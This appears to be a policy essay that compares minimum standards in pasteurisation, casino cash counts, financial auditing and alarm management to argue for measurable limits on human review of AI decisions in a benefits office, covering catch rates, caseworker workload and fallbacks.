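Many food businesses use a method called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). They identify the steps where they can control a hazard, set a "critical limit" for each, monitor it, and decide in advance what to do if a batch fails to meet it.

The classic example is pasteurisation, where a common minimum for milk is 72°C for 15 seconds. Researchers established such minimums by heating milk that contained dangerous bacteria and measuring what survived. In the 1950s, US researchers found that the bacterium that causes Q fever could survive the usual 30 minutes at 61.7°C, so the authorities raised the temperature for that slower method by about 1°C.

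When a thermometer shows that a dairy's milk is too cool, a valve automatically sends it back for reheating. The dairy does not have to find bacteria to know that something has gone wrong. Inspectors test the equipment and can check the dairy's temperature records.

AI oversight has no substitute for measuring errors directly that works as well as the time and temperature rule for pasteurization. Holding milk at 72°C for 15 seconds kills the harmful bacteria whether or not anyone is paying attention. Reading time is the closest equivalent, but 15 minutes with a claim file only gives a caseworker a chance to find an error.

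### Casinos

Casinos run by Native American tribes must follow federal minimum standards for bingo, similar games and some card games. The National Indian Gaming Commission's *Minimum Internal Control Standards* (2012) replaced partial standards from 2008. Tribal regulators may add stricter rules but cannot go below the minimum.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Minimum Internal Control Standards for Class II Gaming* (2012) relies heavily on separating duties. Whoever reviews or authorises an activity must be separate from whoever carries it out. Someone who sells bingo cards, for example, cannot be the only person who verifies a winning card.

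The rules for counting cash are more detailed. At least two people must do the count, or three at casinos with annual gaming revenue above $15 million. They must be independent of the department whose money they count. The same two people cannot routinely work as a two-person team more than four days a week, which makes it harder for them to steal together.

In a tribal casino, the team that counts money from gaming machines cannot see the machines' own totals until it has finished counting and handed over the cash. The person who receives the cash also counts it without knowing the team's total. The casino must document and investigate any difference between the figures that it cannot resolve. For many other activities, the casino sets a threshold for investigating differences, and the tribal regulator must approve that threshold.

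The benefits office could do the same by hiding the AI's recommendation until the caseworker has decided the claim, although the evidence that this improves decisions is mixed. The comparison works best for claims with a clear answer, since two careful people counting the money in a box should get the same total.

A casino that breaks the standards can usually stay open. Before acting, the federal regulator must tell the tribe about the deficiencies and allow a reasonable time to correct them, unless the threat to the casino's integrity is immediate and severe.

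### Financial reporting

US auditors grade weaknesses in a company's controls over its financial reporting. A deficiency exists when a control would not prevent or detect a misstatement in time. A "significant deficiency" is important enough to merit attention from those who oversee the company's reporting. A "material weakness" creates a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time.

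According to the PCAOB, a company's controls as a whole cannot be considered effective if there is a single material weakness. Auditors do not have to put a percentage on "reasonable possibility", but they must consider whether several smaller deficiencies add up to a material weakness and whether another control is precise enough to compensate. Under a similar rule, a benefits office could not offset a serious failure on disability claims with strong performance on simple claims, but it could point to a second check that reliably catches the same errors.

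The grade also determines whom auditors must tell. They report material weaknesses in writing to management and the audit committee, the directors who oversee the company's accounts. They report significant deficiencies in writing to the audit committee, and they report all the deficiencies they know about to management.

A company with a material weakness in its financial reporting controls can keep operating, but its auditor must publish an adverse opinion on those controls. The company can later ask an auditor to confirm that it has fixed the weakness, though the PCAOB's *AS 6115* makes this check voluntary. This approach suits investors, who can read the opinion and sell their shares, but it suits benefits claimants less well because they cannot choose another office.

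### How much do engineers trust a person?

In process safety, an alarm does nothing by itself. A sensor has to detect the problem, the alarm has to reach the operator, the operator has to respond correctly, and a valve or pump has to obey. Engineers treat these four parts as one safeguard and estimate its probability of failure on demand, or PFD, which is how often it fails when the plant needs it. The risk reduction factor is then

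risk reduction factor = 1 / PFD.

*Getting the most from your safety alarms* (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, 2016) gives the example of an accident that a company expects once every 10,000 years. If the company's target is once every 100,000 years, it needs safeguards that together reduce the accident's frequency by a factor of 10. A single safeguard that fails one time in ten provides that reduction.

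Engineers limit how much risk reduction they credit to a person. A group of UK regulators and companies set such a limit in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), published after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. For an ordinary alarm, a company may assume a probability of failure on demand (PFD) no lower than 10%. If the sensor failed 1% of the time, the operator 5% and the valve 2%, the whole safeguard would fail about 8% of the time, but the company would still have to assume 10%.

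To claim a better figure, the company must meet the full requirements of IEC 61511, the international standard for automated safety systems in these industries. A specialist must estimate how likely the operator is to fail to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response or carry it out. Even then, for any safeguard that depends on an operator, the group accepts only the standard's lowest safety level, which reduces risk by a factor of up to 100.

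The limit is low partly because people's performance varies so much. Fialkowski and colleagues reproduce typical figures from IEC 61511, in which a trained person fails between once in 100 and once in 10,000 times when not under stress, and at least half the time under stress. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* reports that some practitioners give an operator's response no credit, while others claim a factor above 10.

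The same calculation works for AI oversight if a missed error counts as a failure:

risk reduction factor = 1 / (1 − *h*).

A factor of 10 means catching 90% of errors. The benefits office's caseworkers, who catch 60%, have a factor of 2.5, and the clinicians in the knee study had a factor of about 3. Applying the process industry's cautious limit to either group would therefore overstate how many errors they catch. One likely reason for the difference is that an alarm alerts the operator to a problem, whereas a caseworker usually has to notice a wrong recommendation without warning. Like the catch rate, the factor does not count false overrides.

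### When a person earns no credit

A company has to justify even a factor of 10. Its procedures must document the correct response, operators must practise it, and someone must always be available to respond. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* warns companies to allow for the slowest likely response, including from new staff and from experienced operators who have never seen the alarm.

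One of its examples is a 20-metre tank filling at 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The designers allow an operator five minutes to stop the flow. In that time 100 cubic metres enter the tank and raise the level by 20 centimetres, so the alarm must sound at least that far below the point where an automatic system takes over. The automatic system needs another two minutes, during which the level rises 8 centimetres. The alarm therefore sounds 28 centimetres below the top, and the tank should not overflow even if the operator does nothing.

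The operator's workload matters too. ISA-18.2, a US standard for alarm systems, treats about six alarms an hour per operator as very likely to be acceptable and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) explains that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act, and see the plant recover before dealing with the next one.

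The standard also covers "floods" of more than ten alarms in ten minutes, which should occur less than about 1% of the time, because an acceptable average can still include dangerous peaks. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

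Fialkowski and colleagues argue that a company may have to give its operators no credit if they receive more than 12 alarms an hour, if they spend more than 5% of the time in an alarm flood, or if the company does not monitor alarm rates. False alarms also reduce the credit, because operators stop trusting the alarm. As the share of false alarms approaches half, operators' response falls towards zero.

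A safeguard must also be independent of what it checks. HSE (2016) told engineers it would not count as a safeguard an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor or has other demands on their time. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes a petrol spill in which the control system failed and the overfill protection failed with it, because the two were not independent. A caseworker who sees only an AI-written summary of the claim is likewise not independent of the AI.

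*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* applies the same reasoning to one person checking another's work. The first person may take less care because they expect the checker to find any mistakes. A company that wants to claim the check reduces risk must explain in writing how the checker would succeed where the first person failed. If it can't, it should claim no risk reduction. Many organisations that promise a "human in the loop" would struggle to write that explanation.

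HSE's inspectors check these claims at major hazard sites. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, they should verify that companies have applied good practice, with stricter expectations for factors above 10. Inspectors using an HSE guide for offshore inspections also check whether a company has analysed the operator's task to show that people can perform it reliably. If staffing falls short, the company should respond with measures ranging from extra supervision to a shutdown.

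If a company needed a tenfold risk reduction from its operators and loses the credit for it, the company no longer meets its own safety target. Even without a fine, it has to add another safeguard or change the process. For temporary failures, *Final element failure alarms* (Kemble, 2022) explains that if a critical safety alarm is out of service for more than one shift, the company must put an interim alarm or procedure in place unless the danger has gone.

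### The five approaches compared

| Industry | Measure | Minimum | Basis for the minimum | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Condition of safety equipment | Usually, all duplicate parts work | Each plant's safety analysis | The company and the NRC | Repair by a deadline or shut down |
| Food (pasteurisation) | Temperature and time | 72°C for 15 seconds | Experiments on bacteria | The dairy and inspectors | A valve sends the milk back |
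| Tribal casinos | Separation of duties and differences between counts | Two or three independent counters; investigation of unresolved differences | Checks and balances against theft and fraud | Tribal and federal regulators | Time to correct the problem, unless the threat is immediate and severe |
| Financial reporting | Misstatements that controls could miss | No material weaknesses | Auditor's judgement of likelihood and size | An independent auditor | A published adverse opinion |
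| Process safety | Reliability of the operator's response; alarm rate | Factor of at most 10 without a full assessment; about six alarms an hour | Reliability estimates and response times | The company and HSE | Loss of credit, so another safeguard may be needed |

Only the pasteurisation limit is based on direct experiments. Process safety limits are partly conventions, because engineers can estimate but not calculate how reliably a person will respond. A regulator for AI decisions can therefore set a minimum without perfect evidence, but it should start with a cautious figure and revise it as evidence arrives.

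### What transfers to AI decisions

The most useful lesson from process safety is to give human vigilance no credit until someone has shown that it works. Suppose a provider wants to reduce the benefits system's weekly errors from 50 to five. Under the process industry's approach, it would have to improve the system or test whether caseworkers catch 90% of the errors before relying on them to do so. The office would lose credit for the caseworkers' checks if they had too many claims to read or if nobody monitored their workload.

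A stated limit also lets a manager act before anyone is harmed. If the office's standard allows each caseworker at most 28 claims a day, a manager can see at nine in the morning that three absences will leave too few people for the day's claims. The office cannot adopt the process industry's figure of six alarms an hour, because reading a claim is a different task, but it can derive its own figure from response times in the same way.

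Nuclear power rules add a deadline for restoring the safeguard. By contrast, M-25-21 requires US agencies to stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, which may be one reason they so often reclassify systems instead. A deadline would let an agency deal with a short staff shortage without abandoning the system. It would also complement ISO's grades, because certifiers can allow months to fix major failures, which is too long when a system issues wrong decisions every day.

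But the 72 hours allowed for repairing a broken generator depend on the second generator still working. The benefits office may have no second safeguard. If its caseworkers normally correct 30 errors a week, six more wrong decisions go through each working day without their review. The office could therefore have time to restore review only if a fallback started immediately. For example, it could keep paying the claims that the system recommends granting and hold the refusals for up to five working days. If it had not restored review by then, it would have to stop using the system and decide claims by hand.

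The fallback should start automatically where possible, like the dairy's valve. For example, software could block a signature until the caseworker has opened the file, so that refusals are held back whenever the office is too busy to look at them.

### What does not transfer

A dairy can measure whether its milk is hot enough to pasteurize, and a nuclear plant can find a broken generator by trying to start it, but a wrongful refusal looks like any other until someone who knows the right answer examines it. Planting known errors for reviewers to catch, as airports do with test images, only partly solves this problem, so an AI standard also needs regular checks of real decisions.

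The harm can also be harder to undo. A dairy can throw away a bad batch and a casino can recount its money, but a claimant who loses their home after a wrongful refusal may never get it back. Some of the harm is to rights, such as the right to a hearing, and good results on average don't make up for denying them. Casinos also have a reason to follow their rules because the rules protect their own money. A benefits office may save money when it wrongly refuses someone, so it needs more outside checking than a casino does.

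A provider can update an AI system overnight, whereas the heat needed to kill a particular bacterium in milk stays much the same from year to year. Retesting AI systems only at set intervals, as nuclear plants do with equipment such as diesel generators, is therefore not enough.

Finally, engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, but few organisations have measured how often their staff catch AI errors. This lack of data is a reason to give overseers less credit, as engineers do with operators.

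### Do fixed limits suit only stable technologies?

One could object that precise limits work for milk because milk doesn't change. A rule for today's claims system might make no sense for an AI agent that gathers evidence, phones an employer and decides the claim itself. A fixed limit could also block improvements. If the law required 15 minutes of review per file, an office could not benefit from a new screen that let caseworkers find the same errors in five minutes.

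This is a good argument against writing one number into law for every AI system, but several of the older industries don't do that either. Nuclear limits come from each plant's own analysis, and a newer part of the Code of Federal Regulations retains limiting conditions but ties them to the accidents analysed for each design. The IChemE Safety Centre says its alarm figures suit large plants with central control rooms, and that other industries may need to adjust them.

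The casino rules also let a tribal regulator approve a different control if it is secure enough to achieve the original's purpose. The tribal regulator must send the federal regulator its reasons within 30 days, and the federal regulator then normally has 60 days to object. An office with a better screen could use a similar procedure to replace the 15-minute minimum if it showed that its caseworkers still caught as many errors.

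Some requirements also depend more on people than on technology. A new model may change which errors occur, but it does not help a caseworker read a 40-page file in 84 seconds or check a tax return that isn't on the screen. Requirements for workload and access to evidence can therefore last longer than a required catch rate, which has to change with the system.

The objection is strongest for AI agents whose failures nobody can yet predict, because there may be no analysis to base a limit on. Nuclear regulators handle a similar problem by requiring the analysis before they grant a licence. Applying that rule to every use of AI would be excessive, since a wrong meeting summary does little harm. But when a system makes decisions about someone's income or liberty, a provider that cannot explain how it might fail is unable to tell the overseer what to catch.
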